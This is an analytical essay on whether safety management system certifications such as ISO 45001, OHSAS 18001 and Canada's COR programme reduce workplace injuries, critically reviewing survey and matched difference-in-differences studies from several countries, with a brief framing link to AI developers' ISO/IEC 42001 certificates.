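# Do safety management system standards reduce incidents, and what follows for AI developers

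## What a safety management standard requires and how its effect is measured

A management system standard is a published set of requirements for how an organisation plans, runs, checks and improves its handling of a subject such as product quality, pollution or worker safety. It does not require the organisation to achieve any particular result. An organisation can pay an outside body to audit it against the requirements, and if it passes, it receives a written statement called a certification. The main standard for worker safety is ISO 45001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published in March 2018. It replaced OHSAS 18001, a British standard that firms in many countries had used for almost two decades.

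Researchers still disagree about how many injuries, if any, these certificates prevent. A certified firm may have fewer injuries because of its certificate, or it may have sought the certificate because it was already safe. The question now matters for AI too, since some developers of the most capable models hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 AI management standard with the same clause structure as ISO 45001.

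Most standards set technical requirements, such as the voltage of a socket or the size of a pallet, and a physical test of the product shows whether it complies. Management system standards cover an organization's processes. Castka and Corbett (2013), in *Management Systems Standards*, trace their rise to the 1980s, when large manufacturers such as Ford and Toyota stopped relying on inspection of incoming parts and began to inspect their suppliers' production processes. Suppliers then faced a separate audit, with separate paperwork, from every customer. ISO 9000, a quality standard published around 1986, replaced these with a single outside audit. Environmental and safety standards later copied this model, so certification has always been partly a way for suppliers to show buyers that they comply.

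### The clauses of ISO 45001

ISO 45001 organizes safety work as a repeating cycle called plan-do-check-act. An organization finds hazards, judges the risks and sets objectives (plan), carries out the plan (do), measures what happened (check), and corrects what went wrong before planning again (act). In a machine shop, managers might identify a press that can crush a hand (plan), fit a light curtain that stops the press when a hand enters (do), and log how often the curtain is on (check). If the log shows that the night shift switches the curtain off, and managers learn that workers do this to keep up with orders, they change the job (act).

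Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard, ISO's *Occupational health and safety management systems* (2018), set out its requirements. Clause 5 requires senior managers to take overall responsibility for preventing injury, provide the money and people needed, and protect workers from reprisals when they report incidents or hazards. Senior managers can delegate the tasks but remain accountable for the result.

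The same clause requires managers to consult workers, which means seeking their views before a decision, and to let them participate, which means involving them in making it. Managers must consult non-managerial staff about the safety policy, the objectives and the audit programme. Those staff must participate in matters closer to their work, such as identifying hazards, choosing controls and investigating incidents. The firm must also look for whatever keeps workers from speaking up and remove it where it can. ISO lists language barriers, threats of reprisal and failure to respond to suggestions.

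Clause 6 requires hazard identification to be "ongoing and proactive", so a single survey is not enough. It covers machines, substances, workload, bullying, non-routine jobs, possible emergencies and past incidents, including those at other organisations. A firm must also assess the risks of a planned change before it takes effect.

Clause 8 ranks the ways to control a hazard in an order that safety engineers call the hierarchy of controls. If workers clean metal parts in a tank of toxic solvent, the best option is to eliminate the hazard, perhaps by buying parts that need no cleaning. The second is to substitute something safer, such as a water-based cleaner, and the third is an engineering control, such as enclosing and ventilating the tank. Training and shorter shifts at the tank rank below these. Gloves and respirators rank last because they depend on every worker using them properly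 every time. Clause 8 also extends the system to contractors and requires the firm to rehearse its emergency response.

Under the standard, incidents include near misses, which are events that could have hurt someone but did not. After an incident, the firm must look for the cause and take corrective action, which means removing the cause to prevent a recurrence. If a machine guard broke because the maintenance schedule was inadequate, the firm must fix the schedule as well as the guard. Workers take part in the investigation, and the firm must tell them about any findings that concern them.

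Clause 9 also requires internal audits and management reviews. In an internal audit, held at planned intervals, auditors the firm selects for their objectivity check whether the system meets the standard and the firm's own rules, and whether staff follow it. In a management review, senior managers examine the audit results, incident trends, progress on objectives and whether resources are adequate.

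The standard sets no maximum injury rate. Its scope clause states that it sets no "specific criteria" for safety performance, and its introduction warns that adoption "will not in itself guarantee" the prevention of injuries. The firm chooses its own objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable". A foundry with 12 injuries per 100 workers can therefore conform if it carries out the required management cycle, while an office with no injuries can fail because it hasn't done an internal audit. Castka and Corbett explain that a standard has to be generic to fit both steel mills and sandwich shops. The underlying assumption is that a firm that has good procedures and follows them will mostly get good results, but whether this holds for injuries has to be tested empirically.

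The standard is deliberately limited to harm to workers and others affected by the workplace. It covers product safety, property damage and environmental impact only where they involve such harm.

### How a factory gets and keeps a certificate

A hypothetical factory with 200 workers wants a certificate because a large customer has asked for one. It first spends some months building and running the system, including at least one internal audit and one management review, so that an auditor has records to examine. Then it applies to a certification body, a firm or institute whose business is auditing. The application gives the number of workers, the sites and the scope. A company may certify one plant and leave out another, but a claim of conformity has to cover every requirement in the standard.

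The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the documents, checks the scope and judges whether the factory is ready. In stage 2, the main part of the audit, the auditor walks the site, interviews managers and workers, and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures.

When practice falls short of a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity, which certification bodies usually grade as minor or major. A three-week gap in the log of guard inspections might count as minor, and the factory could still get its certificate once the certification body accepts a plan to fix the problem. Failure to assess the hazards of a new production line would probably be major, and the certification body would have to confirm that the factory had corrected it before issuing a certificate. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision.

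The certificate lasts three years. An auditor returns each year for a shorter surveillance visit that samples part of the system, and a fuller audit before the certificate expires determines whether it is renewed. CertBetter's *Industry News* describes a price calculator that totals the cost of stage 1, stage 2 and annual surveillance over this three-year cycle.

The factory pays for the whole certification process. Kline writes in *ISO 9001 Certification Number* that organisations that want a certificate hire the outside auditors themselves. Critics have long objected to this arrangement, and Castka and Corbett report that some portray auditors as biased and profit-seeking.

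The main check on certification bodies is accreditation, official recognition that a body is competent to certify. National accreditation bodies, such as ENAC in Spain, grant it and recognise one another through a world association. Since 1 January 2026 that association has been Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, took over the roles of two older organisations, one for certification bodies and one for laboratories. ENAC counts 156 accreditation bodies among the first members. ISO writes the standards but has no part in accreditation and, as ISO (2017) points out, does not certify anyone.

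ISO 45001 does not require accredited certification. A firm can adopt the standard and declare that it conforms, or ask a customer to confirm it. It can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited body. This complicates research, because a group of "uncertified" firms may include some that run the same system as certified firms.

### From OHSAS 18001 to ISO 45001

OHSAS 18001, published in 1999 and revised in 2007, used the same plan-do-check-act logic as ISO 45001, but it was never an ISO standard and did not share the layout that ISO later adopted for all its management standards. A company with certificates for quality, environment and safety had to reconcile documents with different structures. ISO 45001 uses the common layout, with identical core text and shared definitions, so one set of procedures and often one combined audit can serve several standards. On its page for the standard,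 ISO also says that ISO 45001 puts more emphasis on leaders' engagement, requires an analysis of the organisation's context, and pays more attention to improving safety performance itself. Evidence about OHSAS 18001 still bears fairly directly on ISO 45001, though a defender of the new standard can argue that the old results understate its effect.

Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) counted 599,532 valid ISO 45001 certificates, covering 1,011,191 sites, on 31 December 2025. That is about a tenth more than the 542,527 reported for the year before in GlobalSTD's *Infografia ISO Survey 2024 EN* (2025). In 2020 there were only 190,429, according to ISO, but many firms still held OHSAS 18001 certificates then, so part of the later growth comes from those firms switching to ISO 45001. The survey counts only accredited certificates. A revised edition of the standard is in draft and, according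 to 3BL Media's *ISO 45001:2027 Is Coming*, is expected in 2027.

### Counting injuries

To compare firms of different sizes, researchers divide injuries by hours worked. In the United States the usual starting point is the recordable case. Under eCFR's *General recording criteria*, the federal rule on the subject, an employer must record a work injury or illness that leads to death, days away from work, restricted work or a transfer to another job, medical treatment beyond first aid, or loss of consciousness. A cut that needs a plaster does not count, and a cut that needs stitches does. The rate is then

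recordable rate = (number of cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked by all employees.

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the rate is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of a fictitious construction machinery maker with 200 employees, 400,000 hours worked and seven cases. Its rate is 7 × 200,000 ÷ 400,000 = 3.5. Many other countries and companies use a base of one million hours, which would make the same manufacturer's rate 17.5.

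Narrower measures count only the more serious cases. A lost-time injury keeps the worker away from work beyond the day it happened. The Canadian province of Alberta also counts disabling injuries, which are lost-time injuries plus those after which the worker needs modified duties. The DART rate (days away, restricted or transferred) is a close US equivalent. The Hawaii Department of Labor computes it with the same formula but fewer cases. Three of the seven cases at the fictitious factory were DART cases, so its DART rate is 1.5.

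The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives a rate of 2.3 recordable cases per 100 full-time workers in private industry in 2025, including 0.8 with days away from work and 0.5 with only a job transfer or restriction. The recordable case rate varied widely by industry, with 0.3 in finance and insurance, 2.0 in construction, and 4.4 in transportation and warehousing. A certified warehouse will therefore usually have a higher rate than an uncertified bank, whatever the effect of its safety system.

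The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, warns in a letter on the formula that a single injury changes a small workplace's rate far more than a large one's (OSHA, 2016). One injury produces a rate of 10 at a workplace with ten full-time workers, but 0.1 at one with a thousand. A ten-person firm's rate may go from 10 to zero and back to 10 over three years without any change in how the firm works.

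Deaths are even rarer, at 3.5 per 100,000 full-time workers in the US in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Injuries, Illnesses, and Fatalities*. At that rate, a factory with 200 full-time workers would average one death about every 140 years, which is why most studies of certification count injuries rather than deaths.

### Separating selection from treatment

Suppose a researcher finds that certified firms have a lower injury rate than uncertified ones. Part of the gap may be a treatment effect, the change in injuries that certification itself causes. The rest may be a selection effect, a difference that comes from which firms seek certification. A well-run company with a full-time safety manager can pass the audit with little extra work, so it is more likely to apply. Selection can also make certification look less effective than it is, if firms apply after a run of accidents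 or because their trade is hazardous.

In an invented example, a researcher compares firms that obtain certificates with similar firms that do not. The researcher looks at each group's injuries per 100 workers in the year before certification and in a later year.

| | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified firms | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Matched uncertified firms | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
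| Certified ÷ uncertified | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Certified firms already had 20% fewer injuries than uncertified firms before certification, so comparing the two groups only in the later year, when certified firms had 33% fewer (3.0 against 4.5), would overstate the effect of certification. Tracking only the certified firms would also overstate it, because their rate fell by 25% while the rate at uncertified firms fell by 10%.

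The method that deals with both problems is difference-in-differences. It compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

(3.0 ÷ 4.0) ÷ (4.5 ÷ 5.0) = 0.75 ÷ 0.90 = 0.83.

On this estimate, certification reduced injuries by 17%, about half the reduction that the simple comparison suggested. The 0.83 is an incidence rate ratio (IRR), which is one injury rate, or one change in rate, divided by another. A value of 1 means no difference. Researchers also use the term for a plain comparison between two groups, such as 3.0 ÷ 4.5 = 0.67, so a reader needs to know which two quantities were divided to interpret an IRR.

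The calculation assumes that without the certificates, both groups' injury rates would have changed by the same percentage. The certified firms' rate would then have fallen by 10%, from 4.0 to 3.6, and the certificate accounts for the further fall to 3.0. Nobody can observe the 3.6, and it could be wrong. If those firms had just appointed new safety directors who would have brought the rate down to 3.2 anyway, the certificate's true effect would be a fall from 3.2 to 3.0, or only about 6%. Researchers can check whether the two groups' rates moved together in the years before certification. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still not proven, because firms may seek a certificate just as their injury trend is changing for other reasons.

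The assumption can also fail if firms apply after a year that was unusually bad by chance. Their rates will tend to fall back towards normal anyway, so the estimated effect of certification will be too large. Preparing for the audit can make the estimate too small. Our factory spent months fixing hazards before its audit, and if the "before" year includes those months, the baseline already contains some of the benefit.

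Matching makes the assumption easier to accept by pairing each certified firm with an uncertified one that is similar in, say, industry, size and past injuries. Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, paired Korean manufacturing workplaces by number of employees, whether they had a department responsible for safety, and whether they already held a national safety certificate. Such matching removes only recorded differences, so paired firms may still differ in other ways, such as their managers' attitudes to risk. Joo and Baek also had data from only one survey, so they could not measure change, and they called for studies that follow workplaces over time. A matched difference-in-differences study combines the two methods by pairing similar firms and then comparing how their rates change.

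The comparison group also helps separate the standard's effect from events that affect all firms. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that recorded illnesses in US private industry rose from 127,200 in 2019 to 544,600 in 2020, almost entirely because of respiratory cases in the pandemic. In a study that tracked only newly certified firms across those years, the increase might have looked like an effect of ISO 45001.

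Even a well-designed study needs many workers. If each group in the example had 10,000, the estimate of 0.83 would be based on 400 and 300 injuries in the certified firms and 500 and 450 in the others. Allowing only for chance, the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) would be roughly 0.68 to 1.01, which includes 1, or no effect. With 100,000 workers in each group, the interval would narrow to about 0.78 to 0.89. A small study that finds "no significant difference" may therefore have missed a real reduction of 17%.

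Finally, the estimate measures what certification adds to what uncertified firms already do, and they usually have some safety measures in place. Vitrano and Micheli (2024), in *Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions*, distinguish voluntary systems such as ISO 45001 from mandatory ones, which governments enforce through inspections and fines, as under the European Union's 1989 directive on safety at work. Where the law already requires every employer to assess risks, certification can add less, so an IRR from one country may not hold in another, even if the study is well done.

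## Certified and uncertified firms compared at one point in time

The simplest way to look for an effect of certification is to compare the injury rates of certified and uncertified firms at a single date. One survey can supply all the data, but it cannot show what a firm's rate was before certification. In the largest such comparison, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) used a Spanish government survey of 5,147 firms and classed 1,898 of them (37%) as certified to OHSAS 18001.

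Interviewers asked managers how many accidents their firm had had in the previous two years. An accident counted as minor if it led to time off work and as serious if it caused harm such as an amputation or severe burns. The researchers divided each firm's accidents by its number of employees and then averaged these rates across firms.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Uncertified | Certified ÷ uncertified |
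|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 | 0.87 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.63 |
| Fatal | 0.586 | 0.046 | 12.7 |

Certified firms had a 13% lower rate of minor accidents and a 37% lower rate of serious accidents, but their fatality rate was almost 13 times as high. Only the difference in fatality rates was statistically significant.

The researchers also used a regression model to predict each firm's accident rate from its characteristics. Certification alone explained about 0.1% of the variation in minor accident rates. Adding the broad sector (industry, building or services) raised this to 4.6%, and adding firm size raised it to 4.8%. The full model explained 0.3% of the variation in serious accident rates. Partly for this reason, the researchers concluded that certification is "only loosely related" to better safety.

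The low percentages are weaker evidence against certification than they look. At a rate of 60 minor accidents per 1,000 workers, a firm with 20 workers would average 1.2. By chance it might have none or three, so its recorded rate could easily be anywhere from 0 to 150. The published coefficients imply a standard deviation of about 170 per 1,000 across firms, so even if certification halved minor accidents, it would explain less than 1% of the variation. An insurer therefore learns very little about a firm's accident count from knowing that it is certified, but certification could still prevent many accidents across thousands of firms.

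### The fatality rates

The higher death rate among certified firms is more likely to come from how the researchers averaged the firms' rates than from the safety system, since it would be strange for a system to reduce serious accidents and multiply deaths. A single death gives a very small firm an enormous rate. In a two-person firm, the rate is 500 per 1,000, which adds 0.26 to the average of the 1,898 certified firms, nearly half of the 0.586. A death in a firm with 1,000 employees adds only 0.0005.

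A discrepancy between two of the study's tables suggests that something like this happened. One table gives a fatality rate of 1.341, the highest of any sector, for the 374 sampled firms in "other social and personal activities". Another table splits the same sector by certification and gives 0.013 for certified firms and zero for the rest. A single death in a two-person certified firm, included in one table but not the other, would explain the difference almost exactly and reconcile the sector figures with the overall 0.586. Without that firm, the certified average would be about 0.32. More than half of the remainder comes from about 170 certified firms in manufacturing and extraction, where one death in a three-person firm would be enough to account for most of it.

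The number of deaths was certainly small. *Encuesta Nacional de Gestión de la Seguridad y Salud en las Empresas* (Almodóvar Molina, Pinilla García and colleagues), the government's report on the survey, lists eight fatal accidents in two years, apparently after the answers were weighted to match the national mix of firms.

The researchers' test ranks firms instead of averaging them, so one extreme firm cannot explain why the difference was statistically significant. But since nearly all firms had no deaths, the test in effect compares the share of firms with at least one death. Certified firms were larger on average in every sector, and a plant with 500 workers is about ten times as likely to have a death as a plant with 50, even if workers at both are equally safe. The result is therefore poor evidence that work at certified firms was deadlier.

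### Who counted as certified

The 37% is a bigger problem, because it means that a sample of fewer than one in 200 Spanish employers contained more "certified" firms than there were OHSAS 18001 certificates in Spain. *La N+C, motor para la prevención de riesgos laborales* (Fontanals Rodriguez, 2011), a presentation by a director of the Spanish certification body AENOR, gives the number of certificates as 1,200 in 2008 and 1,658 in 2009. The survey's fieldwork ran from February to May 2009.

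The survey did over-represent large firms, which are more likely to have a certificate. It reached about 16% of employers with 500 or more workers, the size group it sampled most heavily. Even if every certificate in Spain had belonged to a firm of that size, the sample should have included fewer than 300 of them. Some certificates cover several sites, and the national count may have missed a few, but neither seems likely to explain a gap this large. AENOR, which describes itself as Spain's leader in this market, says it has certified a little over 1,300 organisations since 2004.

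The survey report's wording may explain this. Almodóvar Molina and colleagues write that 42% of workplaces in firms with 50 or more employees "apply" a safety management system based on OHSAS 18001. A firm can apply such a system without paying for an audit. Some managers may also have said yes because Spanish law already required them to plan prevention and assess risks, which sounds much the same. Their other answers also give reason for some caution, since 39% of workplaces in the metal industry reported no risk of accidents at all.

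Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues report checking some answers, including those on certification, against outside data where possible. Still, most of their 1,898 firms probably had no certificate. Their study is better read as comparing firms whose managers said they used an OHSAS-type system with firms whose managers said they did not.

### Why hazardous industries seek certificates

The Spanish researchers also divided the sample into 51 subsectors and compared each one's share of certified firms with its accident rates. Subsectors with a larger share of certified firms tended to have higher accident rates. The correlation was 0.63 for minor accidents and 0.62 for serious ones, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For deaths it was close to zero. In construction, 45% of firms counted as certified and the minor accident rate was 150 per 1,000. In public administration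 and education, the figures were 29% and 18 per 1,000.

These shares depend on the same doubtful answers, but data on actual certificates show a similar pattern. In Fontanals Rodriguez's breakdown for the end of 2010, construction appears to account for 44% of AENOR's OHSAS 18001 certificates. Only 14% of Spanish employers were construction firms.

Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues explain the pattern with legitimacy theory, the idea that organisations adopt recognised practices partly to look responsible to outsiders. A roofing contractor gets more questions about safety from regulators, customers and neighbours than an accountancy firm does, and a certificate is a convenient answer whether or not it makes the work safer. The researchers had earlier found a similar pattern in the European Union's environmental management scheme, where adoption was six times as intense in the sectors with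 the greatest environmental impact.

Buyers can also demand a certificate. *Survey of Facilities with a Certified Occupational Safety and Health Management System*, a questionnaire for a US Department of Labor study, lists requirements from clients, investors and "host employers" (the companies on whose sites contractors work) among the possible motives for adopting a system. It also asks firms whether they prefer contractors with certified systems. Firms in Spain have had a financial motive since 2010, when a royal decree made certification one of the actions that can help a firm qualify for lower accident insurance contributions.

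However, the correlation compares industries rather than the individual firms that legitimacy theory describes. A dangerous industry can have many certificates even if its safer firms are the ones getting certified, and researchers have found that safer sites in the United States were more likely to seek certification. The Spanish figures fit this possibility, since construction firms in the certified group had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 for other construction firms.

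The mix of industries can hide a benefit of certification. The certified construction firms had 44% fewer minor accidents than their uncertified competitors, but almost six times as many as uncertified employers in public administration and education. Each construction firm in the certified group therefore tends to raise the group's average, even if its safety system works well. Recalculating the study's averages with the same mix of twelve sectors in both groups widens the gap in minor accidents from 13% to about 19%.

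Firm size may explain part of the apparent benefit of certification, because larger firms were more likely to be certified and had lower minor accident rates. Adding firm size to the regression reduced the link between certification and minor accidents by about a fifth.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. Fontanals Rodriguez describes a survey by the University of Oviedo and AENOR of firms that had adopted OHSAS 18001. Of the 131 that replied, 97% also held the quality certificate ISO 9001 and 91% held ISO 14001, its environmental counterpart. Spain as a whole had about one ISO 9001 certificate for every 19 employers. Firms that adopted the safety standard were therefore already unusual in how they documented and checked their work, which may have affected their accident rates before any safety audit.

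### Korean factories under ISO 45001

Joo and Baek tried to remove some of these differences by matching certified Korean factories with similar uncertified ones. Their 652 pairs came from a 2021 survey in which interviewers questioned each factory's safety representative. On a five-point scale, certified factories scored 4.36 for management's leadership on safety, against 4.18 for uncertified ones. They scored 4.32 against 4.16 for worker participation, and 4.60 against 4.52 for how well safety was integrated into running the business. All three differences were statistically significant, though each was less than a fifth of a point. The safety representatives who gave the scores presumably knew whether their factory was certified.

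Certified factories averaged 0.238 injured workers a year, 27% fewer than the 0.326 at uncertified factories, but the difference was not statistically significant. Joo and Baek suggest that factories may have adopted the standard mainly as a symbol, or that it may have been too new for better management to show up in the injury figures.

The study may also have been too small to detect a real reduction. Its table labels the figures next to the averages as standard deviations, but 0.028 is far too small to be the standard deviation of injury counts that are mostly zero and sometimes one or more. It must be the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average. If so, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% fewer injuries at certified factories to about 9% more. A study of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if certification cut injuries by roughly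 half or more. It would miss a true reduction of 27% about two times in three.

The difference in deaths was not significant either, although certified factories averaged 0.026 a year and uncertified ones 0.003. The standard error for the certified group is 0.023, almost as large as the average. This would happen if a single factory had reported about 15 deaths a year and almost all the others none. One workplace probably produced most of the gap, perhaps because of a disaster or a typing error, much as a few tiny firms probably did in Spain.

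The matching was also fairly coarse. Joo and Baek did not match the factories by type of manufacturing, so a certified foundry could be paired with an uncertified clothing factory. If certified factories tended to do more dangerous work, the comparison would understate any benefit. The study matched size only in bands, the smallest being 20 to 49 employees, and counted injuries per workplace, not per hour worked. ISO 45001 came out in 2018 and the injuries date from 2020 and 2021, so some factories may have received their certificates after some of the injuries.

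### Figures from sustainability reports

*Enhancing OSH Performance*, a study of ISO 45001 researched during a master's degree at the University of Greenwich, found a more favourable result using the sustainability reports of 100 large international organisations. Those certified to ISO 45001 or OHSAS 18001 averaged 2.29 recordable injuries per million hours worked, and the others averaged 10.4. Lost-time injury rates were 1.16 for the certified organisations and 2.21 for the others. The certified organisations reported 11 deaths and the uncertified ones 45.

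The study does not give the number of organisations in each group or the number of people they employed, so readers cannot calculate death rates. For example, 45 deaths among three million workers would be a lower rate than 11 among half a million. The study also does not adjust for industry or size, so a large gap between the groups could appear even if the standard had no effect.

Lost-time injuries made up about half of all recordable injuries in the certified group but only about a fifth in the uncertified group, a difference that fewer accidents alone would not obviously explain. The companies may have defined injuries differently, or the certified ones may have recorded fewer minor cases. A unit error could also have distorted the rates, because reading a rate per 200,000 hours as a rate per million makes a company look five times safer than it is.

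The author also surveyed 151 people, recruiting partly through LinkedIn, and 91 of them believed that certified organisations were safer. This result measures the reputation of certificates among people who work in or near the field. The author acknowledges that the sample may be biased and calls for randomised trials and studies that follow organisations over time.

### The US survey of certified workplaces

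The US Department of Labor planned to collect better data, which would have let researchers compare the same workplace before and after certification. The questionnaire for certified workplaces asked when each one had first obtained its certificate, and asked for its hours worked, deaths and recordable cases in every year from 2012 to 2019. The survey had no uncertified group of its own, but it reused questions from a 2011 national survey so that researchers could at least compare certified workplaces' safety practices with those of employers in general.

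No results from the survey appear to have been published. It was part of a Department of Labor project, *Employer Adoption of Voluntary Health and Safety Standards*. The project's page lists a contract end date of February 2023 and two reports, one on how committees write the standards and one on how certification and accreditation work. The department's May 2023 summary covers the content and drafting of the standards and contains no injury figures.

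## What happened to injury rates after certification

The US Department of Labor planned a survey that would have followed certified workplaces over several years. Other researchers have done this by matching lists of certified firms to existing government and insurer injury records. Their estimates of certification's effect range from none to a 28% reduction in injuries.

### The United States and Denmark

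Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, 2024) obtained certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies and matched them to Bureau of Labor Statistics injury figures for individual US workplaces. This avoided the main weakness of the Spanish survey, which relied on managers to report whether their workplace was certified.

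The researchers first estimated each workplace's propensity score, which is its likelihood of seeking an OHSAS 18001 certificate given its recorded characteristics. They matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had similar scores, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. By this estimate, certification reduced total injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. At the Bureau's fictitious machinery maker, which had seven recordable cases a year, a 20% reduction would mean one or two fewer.

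Viswanathan and colleagues also found a selection effect. Workplaces that later got certified already had fewer injuries than comparable workplaces that did not. A buyer can therefore expect a certified supplier to be safer on average, but part of the difference existed before the audit.

In Denmark, workplaces that adopted a certified safety management system had a lower rate of severe accidents than similar workplaces, but almost all of that difference existed before certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used national registers for 2010 to 2018 to compare 805 adopters with 12,297 matched non-adopters. The adopters' rate of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification (rate ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.98), and it was 15% lower three years after (0.85, interval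 0.75 to 0.97). Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 0.99, or practically no change. The researchers found no decrease in the ratio for all reportable accidents either.

They offer two explanations for the early gap. Safer workplaces may have been more likely to seek a certificate, or workplaces may have become safer while preparing for the audit. The first is more likely given the usual preparation time, which Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) put at six to 18 months in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*. Most of the Danish workplaces had therefore probably not started preparing two years before certification.

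The 0.85 compares the two groups after certification, and does not measure the effect of certification. Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that their data did not support an effect. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) nevertheless lists the Danish study among those that found a reduction, and reports it as 15%.

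The Danish data don't rule out a modest reduction in injuries. Each of the two ratios is uncertain by more than 10% either way. If their errors were independent, the change between them could be as large as about 18% in either direction. The real range is probably narrower, because the same workplaces contribute to both ratios, but a true reduction of 10% could easily have gone undetected. Certification may also have had less to add in Denmark, because European Union law already requires every employer to assess risks.

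### Canada's Certificate of Recognition

Much of the remaining evidence comes from Canada, where most provinces have a voluntary programme called the Certificate of Recognition (COR). A firm builds a safety management system and hires an outside auditor to score it. In Alberta, a regular certificate requires a score of at least 80% and lasts three years, with internal audits in the two years between. Certified firms there can get up to 20% off their workers' compensation premiums if they bring their claim costs below a target. Large construction and oil companies also require contractors to hold the certificate to bid for work. By 2016, employers with a valid certificate accounted for 47% of Alberta's workforce.

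*Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) matched 14,377 Alberta firms that became certified with 11,338 that did not, and followed their compensation claims from 2000 to 2015. The lost-time injury rate fell 14% further in the certified firms (IRR 0.86, interval 0.83 to 0.88). The rate of disabling injuries, a broader measure, fell 3% further (IRR 0.97, interval 0.94 to 1.00).

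The method is set out in an earlier report to the Alberta government by McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018), *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*. Simplified, their model is

log(expected injuries) = log(workers) + α + β × (firm ever certified) + λ × (year with a certificate) + adjustments.

The adjustments include calendar year, industry and firm size. The two middle terms separate selection from treatment. β measures how certified firms' injury rate differed from the others' before certification, and λ measures how it changed afterwards. Exponentiating them gives rate ratios, which for lost-time injuries were 1.02 and 0.86. The certified firms therefore started with about the same rate as their matches, then fell 14% below the rate expected if they had followed the matches' trend.

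Before matching, the same two ratios were 1.11 and 0.79, meaning that firms that sought the certificate had 11% more lost-time injuries than other eligible firms, even after adjustment, and that certification appeared to cut injuries by 21%. About a third of that apparent effect disappeared when the researchers matched firms by size, subsector, industry premium rate and year. Alberta's certified firms were thus no safer than others at the start, unlike those in the United States and Denmark. Contract requirements may be part of the reason, since a contractor that needs a certificate to bid will apply for one whatever its safety record.

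Some of the researchers' data choices probably bias the results in the programme's favour. They left out firms that were certified for only one year, some of which may have tried the system and given it up. The certified group therefore contains a larger share of firms where the system worked well enough to keep.

#### Sectors, firm sizes and periods

The Alberta estimates vary widely by industry. Lost-time injuries fell 25% further in certified manufacturers than in matched uncertified firms, 21% further in trade, and 20% further in transport, communication and utilities. The researchers found no effect in oil and gas or in forestry and agriculture. They suggest that factories are easier to manage by procedure because the work stays the same, and that what an auditor sees on one visit is more typical of the rest of the year. In oil and gas, many of the firms counted as uncertified may have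 held an ISO certificate for work abroad, in which case the study compared one certified system with another.

Firms with at least 20 employees had a 16% greater reduction in lost-time injuries than their matches, and smaller firms had a 9% greater reduction. Alberta offers firms with ten employees or fewer a simpler small-employer certificate, for which the owner assesses the firm's system and the certifying association reviews the result. This certificate had little or no effect on injuries, so the 9% for smaller firms must come largely from those that passed the regular audit or an intermediate version of it.

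The effect also grew over time, from 12% in both 2001–2005 and 2006–2010 to 21% in 2011–2015. Experience with the system accounts for only part of this, because the effect among firms in their first three years of certification was also larger in the last period (19%) than in the first (12%). Either the programme improved or it began to attract different firms.

Among the firms certified longest, the reduction in injury rates grew from 12% in the first three years to 27% after 13 years or more. A safety system could well take a decade to become habit. But a firm that has renewed its certificate four times has also survived, kept its customers and gone on paying for audits, so it may have become safer for several reasons.

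#### British Columbia and Ontario

*The effectiveness of COR in preventing work injury* (McLeod, 2019) matched 5,224 certified firms in British Columbia with 4,334 uncertified ones. Results there were similar for matched and unmatched firms. Lost-time injuries fell 12% to 14% further in certified firms than in uncertified ones across the two provinces, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019).

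The two British Columbia studies found different results by sector. The first, from 2015, found the largest reductions in construction and forestry and only small ones in manufacturing, as the Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* (2016) reported. The second, which added newer data and matching, found the largest reductions in manufacturing and forestry, and an effect in construction only after 2009. Neither study found an effect in transport, although transport had one of the largest effects in Alberta.

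The largest estimate comes from the smallest of these samples, in Ontario. In *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system...*, Macpherson and McLeod (2026) matched 346 certified firms with 310 uncertified ones from 2009 to 2020. Lost-time injuries fell 28% further in the certified group (IRR 0.72, interval 0.63 to 0.84). "High-impact" injuries fell 20% further (0.80, interval 0.66 to 0.97), while claims without lost time did not change (1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.08). The benefit was confined to construction and to larger firms. Macpherson and McLeod add that even the construction result may reflect selection they could not measure.

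McLeod offered one reason for the larger figure in a talk to Ontario contractors, reported by the construction news site ConstructConnect. Ontario's construction firms have lower injury rates than those in western Canada, so the same absolute reduction is a larger percentage. For instance, if certification prevented 0.3 injuries per 100 workers, that would be 15% of a rate of 2.0 but 30% of a rate of 1.0. McLeod also expected that the figure might change as the programme moved beyond its early adopters. The effect has not faded so far, since the published study found it was strongest among recently certified firms.

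The Infrastructure Health and Safety Association (IHSA), which runs the programme in Ontario, paid for this study. IHSA's *28% safer workplaces with COR®* calls a system that meets the standard a "guaranteed" way to make a workplace safer, and describes the injury rate of certified firms as 28% lower than that of similar firms. The 0.72 compares changes in the two groups' rates, so a buyer can't tell from it alone how the rates compare today.

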